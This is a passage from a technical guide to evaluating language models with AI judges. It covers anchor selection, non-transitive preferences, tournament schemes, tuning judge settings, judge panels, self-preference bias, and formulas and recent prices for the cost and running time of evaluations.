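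Using several anchors also helps, but less than avoiding the worst one. Rankings from a single random anchor had an average tau of about 0.92 with the round-robin ranking, so using all 22 anchors could add at most 0.08. Replacing o3 with a random model as the anchor added 0.10.

The AlpacaEval results were similar. Among 11 models, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B were the best anchors. Using either one put only one of the 55 model pairs in a different order from the round-robin. Using a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the model family that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses as its anchor, changed the order of six pairs, and using Falcon 40B, the weakest model, changed 11.

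A developer who doesn't know which models are in the middle can find out with a small trial. Informativeness measured on ten prompts had a correlation of at least 0.87 with the full result, and the trial always placed the strongest and weakest models among the three least informative anchors. Trying each of eight models as the anchor on ten prompts takes 280 comparisons, or 560 if each pair of responses is judged in both orders. Which models are in the middle changes as models improve. Arena-Hard v2.0's official anchor for hard prompts, o3 Mini, was the most informative of the 22 models from 2024 and 2025 but would be a weak anchor for a group of today's leading models.

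### Non-transitive preferences

Comparing two models with an anchor instead of with each other can rank them only if the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge that prefers A to the anchor and the anchor to B also prefers A to B. Judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on AlpacaEval's prompts.

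Xu and colleagues found that, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of prompts for three models of very different strength and 8.5% for three closely matched models. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the rate was 21% to 23% however far apart the models were. Most of these cases were mild, such as when A beat B and B beat C but A and C tied. When the researchers stopped counting near-even verdicts as ties, the rate was at most 2.9% for either judge. In a study of summaries, Zarei and colleagues looked at groups of three whose verdicts all stayed the same when the order was changed, and found that at most 1.7% formed a cycle.

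Position bias partly explains why a judge's preferences can be non-transitive, as when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Non-transitive results were much more common on prompts where the order of the answers had changed a verdict. For GPT-4 Turbo, judging each pair in both orders instead of one random order reduced them by 17% to 44%. Some remained even where order made no difference, perhaps because the judge gives weight to different qualities in different pairs. Letting the judge declare ties made non-transitivity more common.

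Cycles mostly disappear when a developer averages over hundreds of prompts. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with each other, judging each pair in both orders, and found no cycle in the overall win rates. When they judged each pair only once, in random order, at least one cycle appeared: Qwen 1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen 1.5 72B.

Smaller inconsistencies remain after averaging. GPT-4 Turbo was level with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. A difference of four points can easily change the order of similar models. When each of the 20 models was used as the anchor in turn, only 20% of models had the same rank every time.

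Xu and colleagues proposed a round-robin to address non-transitivity. With length control, it reduced the number of model pairs ordered differently than in Arena's ranking from 17 to 13 out of 190 and raised rho from 0.950 to 0.964, but it took ten times as many comparisons as a single anchor. Length control had a much larger effect, reducing the number of such pairs in AlpacaEval from 35 to 17 with no extra judging. Together with Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results, this suggests that non-transitivity is a minor reason for disagreement with people, although it can still determine the order of adjacent models.

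### Tournaments

A tournament keeps much of the benefit of a round-robin by skipping the most predictable matches. Xu and colleagues' version, called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), takes its name from the chess tournaments in which players meet opponents with similar scores. It adds one model to the ranking at a time:

1. Compare the new model with a randomly chosen model from the ranking, on every prompt.
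2. Fit Bradley–Terry strengths to all the results so far.
3. Compare the new model with the closest model in strength that it hasn't yet met.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the number of opponents reaches log₂ of the number of ranked models, rounded up.

A new model joining a ranking of 20 therefore plays five matches. Building a ranking of 10 models from scratch takes 22 of the 45 possible matches, or 22,000 judgements if each match uses 500 prompts, judged in both orders. For 20 models, it takes 65 of 190. SWIM agreed with Arena almost as well as the full round-robin did, although Xu and colleagues tested this only without length control. The matches must run one after another because each result determines the next opponent.

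Cutting too many pairs from the schedule makes the ranking unstable. *HumorRank* (2026) used a similar method to rank nine models by their jokes and checked whether two judges produced the same order. The average tau between the judges was 0.889 with all 36 pairs on each prompt, 0.861 with 12 pairs and 0.806 with eight. The first drop is equivalent to the judges disagreeing on the order of half a pair more of the models, and the second to one further pair. These figures measure agreement between judges, so they don't show how well rankings from the shorter schedules match human taste.

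### Which scheme to use

When there are only two models, the judge should compare them directly, in both orders. With 500 prompts this takes 1,000 judgements, the same number as scoring every answer separately. Comparing each model with an outside anchor would take 2,000 and waste many of them on prompts where both models get the same verdict. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair for three models too, since this takes three comparisons per prompt, the same number as using an outside anchor.

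**A set of checkpoints.** Versions saved during training usually have a natural anchor, such as the model now in use or the one training started from. Comparing each checkpoint with the anchor shows directly whether it is an improvement. This is weaker evidence about which checkpoint is best, because two checkpoints that both beat the anchor may get the same verdict on most prompts. A developer can then run a round-robin among the leaders. For ten checkpoints and 500 prompts, comparing each with the anchor takes 10,000 judgements and a round-robin among the top three takes 3,000, compared with 45,000 for a full round-robin. Once most checkpoints beat the anchor easily, a stronger one is needed. Pointwise scores from a strong judge are a cheaper way to follow progress during training, but checkpoints often differ too little for individual scores to separate them.

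**A public ranking.** A mid-ranked anchor is the practical choice for ranking dozens of models, because each new entry then takes only 1,000 judgements on 500 prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise publishing the share of informative comparisons with the ranking, so that readers can see when the anchor has become too weak. Replacing the anchor means judging every listed model again. A tournament like SWIM avoids this because it compares new models with others near their own level, but on a list of 50 models each entry takes six times as many judgements.

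## Choosing and configuring the judge

The same language model can judge better or worse depending on its instructions, the form of its verdict and how many times it judges each pair. The table lists the main settings.

| Setting | Options | Effect on price |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Small or large, open-weight or closed | Large: prices per token can differ more than tenfold |
| Instructions | General or with specific criteria, with or without a worked example | Small, unless the example is long |
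| Output format | A letter, a five-level verdict, or a score for each answer | Small |
| Reasoning before the verdict | None, a short explanation, or the judge's own answer to the prompt | Often large, because output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens |
| Temperature | From 0 (nearly the same output every time) to 1 (more random) | None |
| Repeats | One judgement per pair, or several to average | Nearly proportional, unless the provider charges for the input only once |

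### Searching 4,480 judge settings

Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, tested these settings in combination. They used seven open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, four temperatures, one or both orders of answers, and 80 versions of the instructions. Each version asked for the verdict in one of five formats:

- the letter of the better answer
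- a five-level verdict like Arena-Hard's
- a score from 0 to 10 for each answer
- a single number from 0 to 1 for the direction and strength of the preference
- scores on five qualities, such as clarity and conciseness, which the software averages

The versions also differed in whether they included a worked example, asked for the judge's own answer, asked for an explanation, and required JSON, a format that software can read easily. Five formats and four yes-or-no options make 80 versions, for a total of 7 × 4 × 2 × 80 = 4,480 settings.

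Ranking a set of models with every setting would have been expensive, so the researchers measured how often each judge matched individual Arena voters. Distinguishing two judges takes fewer judgements with this measure than with rho. In a trial with 6,500 judgements per judge, Qwen 2.5 72B matched the voters on 50% of battles and Qwen 2.5 32B on 48%, with standard errors of 0.6 percentage points. Ties count as a third outcome, so random choices would match 33% of the time. The two judges' rhos were 0.88 and 0.90, with standard errors of 0.07 and 0.05, which are far too large to separate them.

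The search then dropped poor settings early:

1. All 4,480 settings judged 400 battles.
2. The best 1,200 judged 1,200 battles.
3. The best 400 judged 3,548 battles.

The best settings were chosen on price as well as accuracy, so a setting lost its place if others were both cheaper and more accurate. The three rounds took 4.65 million judgements and cost about $2,100 in rented computing time. Testing every setting on every battle would have taken 15.9 million judgements.

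The "1/1000" in the paper's title compares this sum with an estimated $2.2 million for running Arena-Hard on 20 models with every setting. Most of the difference arises because the estimate assumes GPT-4 Turbo's fees, while the search used much cheaper open-weight models as judges. At the search's own cost per judgement, the same run on all 500 Arena-Hard prompts would have cost about $21,000, or twice that if each pair of answers were judged in both orders. The search method itself therefore saved roughly 90% to 95%.

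A short first round can discard good settings by chance. With 400 battles, the standard error of a judge's agreement with voters is about 2.5 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the two Qwen models. Keeping over a quarter of the settings makes it less likely that a good one is lost. Luck also inflates the top score when so many settings are compared, so Salinas and colleagues tested the final judges on 3,000 battles that the search had not used.

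### The settings that won

The researchers counted how often each option appeared among the 100 settings that best matched voters in the first round. The choice of judge model mattered most. Larger models usually did better, and Llama 3 did better than Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 2.

The judge's output format mattered almost as much as the choice of judge model, and asking for a separate score for each answer worked best. Using a low temperature and judging each pair of answers in both orders also helped. Including a worked example in the prompt helped large judge models but hurt small ones. Requiring JSON output made little difference.

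Asking the judge to explain its verdict or to write its own answer to the prompt reduced its agreement with voters. Arena-Hard's judge does write its own answer before comparing the two it receives. Leaving out this step makes each judgement cheaper. However, the drop in agreement was found with models released in 2024, and Salinas and colleagues warn that it may not occur with newer models trained to reason at length.

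The table compares the best judge of each size with several alternatives. The match with voters comes from the 3,000 held-out battles, and rho compares rankings of 20 models on Arena-Hard's prompts with Arena's ranking.

| Judge | Match with voters | Rho (standard error) | Cost per 1,000 annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, under 10 billion parameters | 45% | 0.81 (0.10) | $0.21 |
| Tuned, medium | 47% | 0.93 (0.05) | $0.48 |
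| Tuned, large | 49% | 0.86 (0.09) | $0.48 |
| Arena-Hard's instructions, GPT-4o mini | 50% | – | $1.20 |
| Arena-Hard's instructions, GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.90 (0.06) | $50 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 42% | – | $8.60 |
| PandaLM-7B | 38% | – | $6.00 |
| Always the longer answer | 42% | 0.50 (0.21) | – |

The tuned medium judge ranked models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo for a hundredth of the price. On single battles, though, tuning did not improve on Arena-Hard's own instructions. GPT-4o mini with those instructions agreed with voters slightly more often than any tuned judge did, at more than twice the price.

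JudgeLM and PandaLM are judges fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of verdicts. Neither did better than always choosing the longer answer. Salinas and colleagues attribute this to Arena's prompts being longer and more complex than those in the judges' training data.

Instructions that worked well for one large model generally worked well for the other large models, and the same was true among small models. A developer who replaces a judge with one of similar size can therefore probably keep the same instructions, but should retest them when moving to a much smaller model.

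### Prices and agreement of current judges

Lushtaku and colleagues built the winning settings into JudgeArena. The judge reads both answers and gives each a score from 0 to 10, usually without an explanation. The software converts the scores into a probability that answer B is better:

P(B is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(s_B − s_A))).

Scores of 6 for A and 8 for B give a 65% probability that B is preferred, and scores of 1 and 10 give 94%. A narrow preference therefore counts less than a clear one, unlike in a plain vote for A or B. Using these probabilities also made the simulated Elo ratings that JudgeArena computes from a judge's verdicts more accurate.

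The table compares ten judges with Arena's voters on English prompts, with 100 prompts for each of 20 recent models. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Judge | Price per 1,000 judgements | Kappa | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.25 | 0.17 (0.14–0.20) | 0.72 (0.36–0.91) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.36 | 0.11 (0.08–0.14) | 0.75 (0.39–0.91) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | $0.43 | 0.12 (0.09–0.15) | 0.75 (0.41–0.93) |
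| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.44 | 0.13 (0.10–0.16) | 0.78 (0.47–0.92) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | $0.47 | 0.17 (0.13–0.20) | 0.73 (0.37–0.91) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | $4.07 | 0.14 (0.11–0.17) | 0.67 (0.28–0.87) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | $4.16 | 0.15 (0.12–0.18) | 0.69 (0.29–0.92) |
| GPT-5.4 nano, AlpacaEval's instructions | $0.38 | 0.11 (0.08–0.14) | 0.73 (0.37–0.91) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, Arena-Hard's instructions | $1.14 | 0.16 (0.12–0.19) | 0.75 (0.41–0.93) |
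| Skywork-Critic 70B (fine-tuned) | $0.74 | 0.08 (0.05–0.11) | 0.48 (0.03–0.80) |

Among the seven tuned configurations in the upper rows, price did not predict quality well. Gemma 4 31B was the cheapest and tied with Gemini 3.1 Flash for the highest kappa. The largest Qwen model cost almost 17 times as much as Gemma and had a slightly lower kappa. Arena-Hard's longer procedure more than doubled the cost of running Gemini 3.1 Flash without a measurable gain.

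The kappas are precise enough to show that Gemma matched individual voters better than GPT-5.4 nano did. The rhos are too imprecise to show which judge ranks models best, since those of the seven tuned configurations differ by at most 0.11 and the narrowest interval is 0.45 wide. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the highest rho, but that is no reason to prefer it. Resampling the differences between judges might distinguish some of them, because every judge ranked the same 20 models, but Lushtaku and colleagues report only a separate interval for each judge.

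A developer can reasonably start with the cheapest judge that has a high kappa and then test it on the kinds of prompts and models it will judge. One reason to test it is that judges may be unreliable in some languages. The researchers measured kappa for every language with at least 100 battles and found three in which the judges might have been doing no better than chance. JudgeArena excludes those languages by default. Translating the judge's instructions into Arabic, Polish, Ukrainian or Chinese changed models' win rates by at most two percentage points.

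### Repeated judgements and specific criteria

Running a judge several times and averaging its scores may improve it. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), by two researchers at the company Composo AI, tests this and three other methods on 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a successor to the RewardBench test of judges. Each example has four answers, one of them correct, and the judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 10. The judge passes only if it scores the correct answer above the other three, so a tie counts as a failure.

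| Judge | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one judgement | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one judgement, specific criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, eight judgements | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight judgements, specific criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight judgements, specific criterion | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight judgements, specific criterion | 85.8% | 1.3 |
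| GPT-5.4 nano, eight judgements | 71.4% | 0.4 |

The specific criterion is a one-sentence instruction to the judge that depends on the type of question. For mathematics, the instruction is to focus on whether the reasoning is valid and the final answer correct. It adds almost nothing to the cost, and with GPT-5.4 it helped most clearly on mathematics, where accuracy rose by 12 points.

Eight judgements cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges for the input once. Averaging three judgements gave about 70% of the gain from averaging eight. Smaller models improved most, by 19.1 points for GPT-5.4 nano and 14.4 for GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 9.8 for GPT-5.4. Averaging a small model's scores was therefore a better use of money than a single judgement from a large model.

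Two other methods were not worth their cost. Showing the judge an example answer with its score raised the accuracy of a single judgement by one or two points, but added almost nothing to the accuracy of an average of eight. Adding judgements from the large model where the small model's scores varied most gave 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the basic cost. GPT-5.4 mini alone, averaged over eight judgements, reached 79.2% for less. The variation in its scores was a weak guide to which answers it had misjudged.

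Part of the benefit of repeats comes from how ties are scored. GPT-5.4 produced ties on 20.4% of examples with one judgement but only 4.5% with eight. If every tie had been between the correct answer and one other, breaking ties at random would have raised accuracy to about 82% with one judgement and 84% with eight, so repeats would have added only about two points. Pairwise judges that must pick a winner don't produce ties, so they may gain much less from repeats.

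Temperature also affects how much repeated judgements help. It made little difference to GPT-5.4's accuracy with a single judgement. With eight judgements, accuracy was 77.1% at a temperature of 0 and 81.5% at 1, because averaging corrects more error when the scores vary more. This is consistent with Salinas and colleagues' finding that low temperatures work best, since they did not average repeated judgements of the same order. Averaging also improved accuracy at a temperature of 0, which shows that this setting doesn't guarantee identical output.

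RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a judge recognises accurate, relevant and safe answers, which Arena's voters do not always prefer. Developers who want to predict preference should therefore test any new criterion against human votes.

### Panels of judges

Averaging one judge's verdicts does not remove its consistent biases. A panel of different judges can reduce these biases if the judges make different mistakes. Li and colleagues tried this on Arena-Hard by combining verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

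| Judge | Rho with Arena | Separability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.932 | 87.4% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.952 | 82.1% | 0.064 |
| Both | 0.965 | 89.5% | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.705 | 81.6% | 0.196 |

The pair had the highest rho and separability, but its lead over Gemini alone on rho is small for a test of 20 models, and its Brier score was no better than Gemini's. The pair also used twice as many judgements, which would raise separability somewhat even without a second model. It combined the best two of the four judges tested, so the result does not suggest that adding a weak judge such as Llama 3 70B would help.

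How much a larger panel adds depends on how often its members are wrong about the same things. If k equally accurate judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent judges, with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

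By the same formula, two judges with this correlation are worth 1.44 independent ones, and five are worth 1.95. The upper limit, however many judges are used, is 1/φ, or 2.56. The nine judges were assigning labels with known correct answers, such as "contradiction", so the correlation may differ for chat preferences. But any substantial correlation makes a third or fourth judge much less useful than the second.

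Panels of small judges are attractive because they are cheap. *AsymmetryZero*, by Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company PortexAI, compared a panel of five small open-weight judges (4 to 8 billion parameters) with a panel of five large ones, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Each panel decided by majority vote whether AI agents' answers to mainly scientific tasks met criteria written by experts.

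The small panel cost $0.0019 per criterion, about 97% less than the large panel's $0.064, and took 82% less time. It reached the same decision as the large panel on 84% of criteria. Its members split three to two on 31% of decisions, compared with 9% for the large panel.

Many of these differences cancelled out in the final scores. Both panels ranked the four tested models in the same order, but the large panel gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 34.1%, while the small one gave them 37.3% and 31.4%. The gap between the two models was therefore 15.5 points with the large panel but only 5.9 with the small one, so the panels could easily have ranked two closely matched models differently. The researchers collected no human labels, so they can't say which panel was right when the two disagreed. They also didn't test a single large judge, which at these prices would cost about seven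 times as much as the whole small panel but only a fifth as much as the large panel.

Even a panel of strong models can't outvote a bias that most of its members share. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared answers that differed only in the position of an advertisement. When the advertisement had no label, people liked it most late in the answer, but seven of eight judge models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, liked it most after the answer. The judges also changed an average of 31% of their verdicts when the order of the answers changed.

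A majority vote of all eight judges predicted people's choices less accurately than Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model fine-tuned on human choices from the same task. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was less accurate than every judge on the panel. This result is consistent with the poor results of fine-tuned judges on Arena battles, because here the training and test examples were of the same kind and the task is much narrower than general chat. A panel is most useful when its members come from different companies, perform about equally well alone and show different biases on the developer's own examples.

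### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own answers, or those of models from the same company, more than people do. Measuring this requires human votes on the same models, because a judge's own family may have a high win rate with people too.

Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's ranking on Arena-Hard with Arena's ranking for hard prompts. GPT-4 Turbo placed five OpenAI models an average of 0.6 positions higher than people did, and four Claude models an average of 1.0 positions lower. (The paper gives 0.8 for Claude, apparently because the researchers divided the total by five instead of four.) The effect is small but can reverse the order of neighbouring models from the two companies. The comparison can't show the cause, since the judge may favour a style that OpenAI's models share rather than the models themselves.

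With Gemini 1.5 Pro added as a second judge, the ranking no longer favoured OpenAI's models. They averaged 0.4 positions lower than in the human ranking, and the Claude models averaged 0.5 higher. But the two judges together did not place individual models more accurately than GPT-4 Turbo alone. Across the nine models, the shifts from the human ranking add up to seven positions with GPT-4 Turbo alone and eight with both judges, mainly because Claude 2.1 rose by three. Each company's average can therefore be close to the human ranking even when individual models are misplaced.

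Self-preference matters most when the candidates come from different companies and one of them also made the judge. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a company with no model in the comparison. Open-weight judges can show self-preference too, as Lushtaku and colleagues point out, but outsiders can examine them more easily. Self-preference matters less when a developer compares versions of a single model, because any advantage the judge gives that model's family applies to all of them. If the anchor comes from the judge's family, as in AlpacaEval 2.0, self-preference lowers every other model's win rate but has less effect on their order.

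### Consistent judges that disagree with people

A judge that gives the same verdict every time may seem reliable, but it can repeat the same mistake. If a judge's score for an answer differs from the human score by an average of b, and its repeated scores have a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error after averaging k repeats is

b² + σ²/k.

Averaging repeated judgements reduces only the second term. If b is 10 points on a 100-point scale and σ is 5, the expected squared error is 125 with one judgement and about 103 with eight. A more consistent judge, with σ of 1 but b of 20, has an error of about 400 however many judgements are averaged.

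*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that a judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with people. Two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each scored 300 answers three times, and nine people scored the same answers. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers and Qwen for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. Llama was less accurate than Qwen despite being more consistent, and it overrated answers by an average of 23 points out of 100.

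Disagreement among people can't explain these results, because the correlation between any two of the nine annotators averaged 0.967. The two judges agreed with each other (0.531) more than either agreed with people, so agreement between judges can't replace a check against human ratings. Both judges are old, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters, so the correlations are weak evidence of how current judges would perform on current models.

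Low consistency is still a sign that a judge is probably poor. Among the 400 settings in the last round of Salinas and colleagues' search, those that changed their verdicts more often when the answers were reordered tended to match voters less often, with a correlation of −0.79.

### When a judge changes or disappears

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o leaves m-Arena-Hard, a multilingual version of Arena-Hard, without its original judge. The old scores are still a valid record of that judge's preferences, but comparing them with a new judge's scores can produce a false ranking. A model may score three points higher than last year's version only because the new judge is more lenient.

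The safe solution is to have the new judge reassess every model on the list. This is cheap if the developer has saved the answers. For 20 models and 1,000 judgements each, it would cost $5 with Gemma 4 31B at JudgeArena's price and $83 with Qwen 3.5 122B. If the old judge is still available, the developer can run both on the same answers to see which changes in the ranking come from the judge.

Silent updates are harder to notice. Lail and Markham warn that Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which hosted their OpenAI judges, can switch between deployments of a model without telling users. A developer can detect large changes by re-judging a fixed set of, say, 200 pairs of answers before each important evaluation. If the judge normally repeats 95% of its verdicts, a fall to 85% is far too large to be chance. With a judge as cheap as Gemma, the check costs about five cents.

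An open-weight judge avoids both problems if the developer keeps a copy of the model's files. Results can still vary slightly between runs because graphics processors don't always perform calculations in the same order. The surrounding software can also change, and Lushtaku and colleagues warn that scores from different versions of JudgeArena will probably not be comparable.

JudgeArena therefore saves a record of every run, with the exact command, all settings, the software versions and the number of wins, losses, ties and missing verdicts. It also stores hashes of the judge's instructions and the list of prompts, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the text. Missing verdicts can affect the score. In an example run of 30 prompts, the software had no usable verdict for two, and the reported win rate of 14.3% covers only the other 28. If the evaluated model had won both missing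 comparisons, its win rate would have been 20%.

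## Working out the cost and running time

An automatic evaluation has two costs: generating the answers and judging them. If M models answer P prompts and the evaluation takes J judgements, then

cost = M × P × (a·p_in + b·p_out) + J × (c·q_in + d·q_out).

Here a and b are the average numbers of tokens in a prompt and an answer, and c and d are the average numbers of tokens the judge reads and writes. The evaluated models cost p_in per input token and p_out per output token, and the judge costs q_in and q_out per token. The judge reads its instructions, the prompt and usually two answers. Long answers therefore increase the cost twice, first as the model's output and then as input to every judgement.

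For the running time, suppose a stage takes N calls of s seconds each on average, with W calls running in parallel, after a start-up time of t₀. Then

time ≈ t₀ + N × s / W.

Lushtaku and colleagues limited their judge to 32 parallel calls. At that limit, 1,000 three-second calls take 94 seconds. If the provider allows only 300 requests a minute, they would take at least 200 seconds. A single two-minute call that starts last can also extend the run from 94 seconds to more than 200.

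Start-up time inflates running-time estimates based on short trials. In a sample run of JudgeArena, two models and a judge running on the developer's hardware took 325.7 seconds to process 30 prompts. Scaling that up to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts gives 2.4 hours, but much of the time in the sample run probably went on loading the models, which takes as long for 30 prompts as for 805.

### AlpacaEval's table of annotators

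AlpacaEval's table, compiled in 2023 and 2024, is the earliest clear statement of the trade-off between price, speed and agreement. It uses about 650 instructions, each with four human opinions, and measures agreement as how often an annotator matched the majority. The prices cover only the judging.

| Annotator | Price per 1,000 | Seconds per 1,000 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval's instructions | $13.60 | 1,455 | 69.2% |
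| GPT-4 Turbo, with an explanation | $6.30 | 1,989 | 68.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, verdict only | $5.50 | 864 | 68.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | $0.40 | 209 | 67.5% |
| GPT-4, basic instructions | $12.50 | 1,037 | 66.9% |
| GPT-4, AlpacaFarm's instructions | $15.30 | 878 | 66.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, single token (version 2.0's default) | $4.30 | 228 | 65.7% |
| One crowd worker | $300.00 | 36,800 | 65.7% |
| Claude | $3.30 | 173 | 65.3% |
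| GPT-4, LMSYS's instructions | $13.90 | 17,982 | 65.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | $8.70 | 121 | 64.1% |
| Always the longer answer | $0 | 0 | 62.2% |
| ChatGPT | $0.80 | 285 | 57.3% |

Several judges matched the majority more often than a single person did, at a small fraction of the price. More expensive judges didn't reliably agree with people more often. Llama 3 70B cost 34 times less than the original GPT-4 judge, and its agreement with people was only 1.7 percentage points lower. With 650 instructions, each figure has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so the table doesn't show which of the two was better. Llama favoured long answers more strongly, choosing the longer one 79% of the time, above the 70% maximum that AlpacaEval's developers recommend. ChatGPT wasn't worth paying for, since it agreed with people less often than the free rule of picking the longer answer.

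The developers report paying crowd workers $21 an hour, but $300 for 36,800 seconds comes to about $29 an hour. The time is an estimated median, so slower workers may account for the difference. The table also lists two GPT-4 Turbo judges under the same name. The one that costs $4.30 is almost certainly the default judge in version 2.0, because the developers mention that judge when describing the table and no other row matches it.

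The running times are the least reliable figures in the table. GPT-4 took five hours with LMSYS's instructions and 24 minutes with AlpacaEval's, although the two runs cost nearly the same and so must have involved similar amounts of text. AlpacaEval's developers warn that the times depend on each user's rate limits and on how busy the provider is.

The original GPT-4 judge would have cost $10.95 and taken 20 minutes for all 805 prompts, missing AlpacaEval's targets of under $10 and under five minutes. Version 2.0's default judge met both targets, costing $3.46 and taking about three minutes.

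### Judging prices since 2024

In 2024 Li and colleagues put the cost of Arena-Hard's 1,000 judgements at $20. In 2026 Lushtaku and colleagues used Arena-Hard's instructions with Gemini 3.1 Flash as the judge for $1.14 per 1,000 judgements, about one-eighteenth as much. But the two figures are for different texts. The $20 covers difficult prompts and answers from 2023 and 2024 models, while the $1.14 covers ordinary English prompts from Arena and answers from newer models.

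The $20 also looks too low. Li and colleagues give GPT-4 Turbo's input price as $10 per million tokens, so $20 pays for 2,000 input tokens per judgement and leaves nothing for the judge's own answer and verdict. Salinas and colleagues give the cost of the same set-up as $50 per 1,000 annotations. The fall in price may therefore have been more than eighteenfold.

Prices per token have kept falling in 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the judges Lail and Markham tested, cost $1 per million input tokens, and the newer Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10. The next table uses rates from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* from late November and early December 2026, except for the GPT-6 Luna rate, which comes from a separate OpenAI price list. The costs are based on a judge reading 1,700 tokens (300 of instructions, 200 of prompt and two answers of 600 each) and writing 20.

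| Judge | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 1,000 judgements | 1,000 judgements in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.18 | $0.09 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.18 | $0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $3.60 | $1.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $3.60 | $1.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $7.20 | $3.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $14.40 | $7.20 |
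| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $14.40 | $7.20 |

These prices don't measure the judges' quality. Luna costs the same as Haiku 5.5, but in Han and Kim's study it was the judge that ordered models no better than chance.

The figures also assume that the judge doesn't reason before its verdict. If Sonnet 5.5 wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning each time, 1,000 judgements would cost $13.60 instead of $3.60.

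### When answers cost more than judging

Many current models reason at length before they answer, and providers charge for this reasoning as output. Suppose a model with Sonnet 5.5's prices answers 500 prompts. If each answer is 600 tokens long, the total cost is $3.20. If the model also writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning per prompt, the total rises to $28.20. Judging the answers in both orders costs $3.60 with Sonnet 5.5 as the judge and $0.18 with Haiku 5.5.

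A chat model's reasoning needn't make judging more expensive, because the judge doesn't need it. JudgeArena can remove the reasoning before sending an answer to the judge, and Lushtaku and colleagues did this when they compared eight open-weight models.

A few very long answers can account for most of a run's cost and time. Lushtaku and colleagues capped reasoning at 32,768 tokens, and Qwen 3.5 9B reached the cap on 10.7% of its answers. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, that much reasoning costs 33 cents per answer, so 50 such answers would add $16 to a run of 500 prompts. A model that writes 80 tokens a second would take almost seven minutes to produce each one.

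Lowering the token cap saves money, but the benchmark then tests a different configuration from the one people use. A generous cap probably does little harm. Lushtaku and colleagues found that many of the answers that reached their limits were degenerate text, which more tokens would not have fixed.

### Ways to save, and what they cost

Before cutting anything, a developer should work out which of the formula's two parts is larger. In the example with long reasoning, showing Haiku 5.5 as judge the answers in only one order would save nine cents on a bill of more than $28.

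Storing answers is the safest way to save money and time. A benchmark can supply the anchor's answers, and a developer can reuse each model's answers in every later comparison. But if a provider updates a model without announcing it, the stored answers come from a version that is no longer available. AlpacaEval's software also stores verdicts, and returns the old verdict without calling the judge when it is given the same pair of answers again. Anyone measuring a judge's consistency has to turn this off, or the judge will seem perfectly consistent.

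Batch processing lowers the price without changing the judge, but the results take longer to arrive. The developer submits all the requests in one file and collects the results later. According to OpenAI's *Batch API*, batches of up to 50,000 requests cost half the usual price and finish within 24 hours, often sooner. Anthropic offers the same discount. According to its *Batch processing*, a batch can hold up to 100,000 requests, and most batches finish within an hour. For four of its models, including GPT-6.2 Sol and Luna, OpenAI also takes 30% off requests that can wait two hours and 40% off those that can wait eight.

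Delays add up when one step depends on another. Judging can't start until the answers have been generated, so an evaluation that runs both steps in batches could take two days. A tournament in which a new model plays five matches in turn could take five days for the judging alone. OpenAI cancels batch requests that are unfinished after 24 hours. The developer should resubmit these instead of leaving them out, because the missing prompts may be unusually long or difficult.

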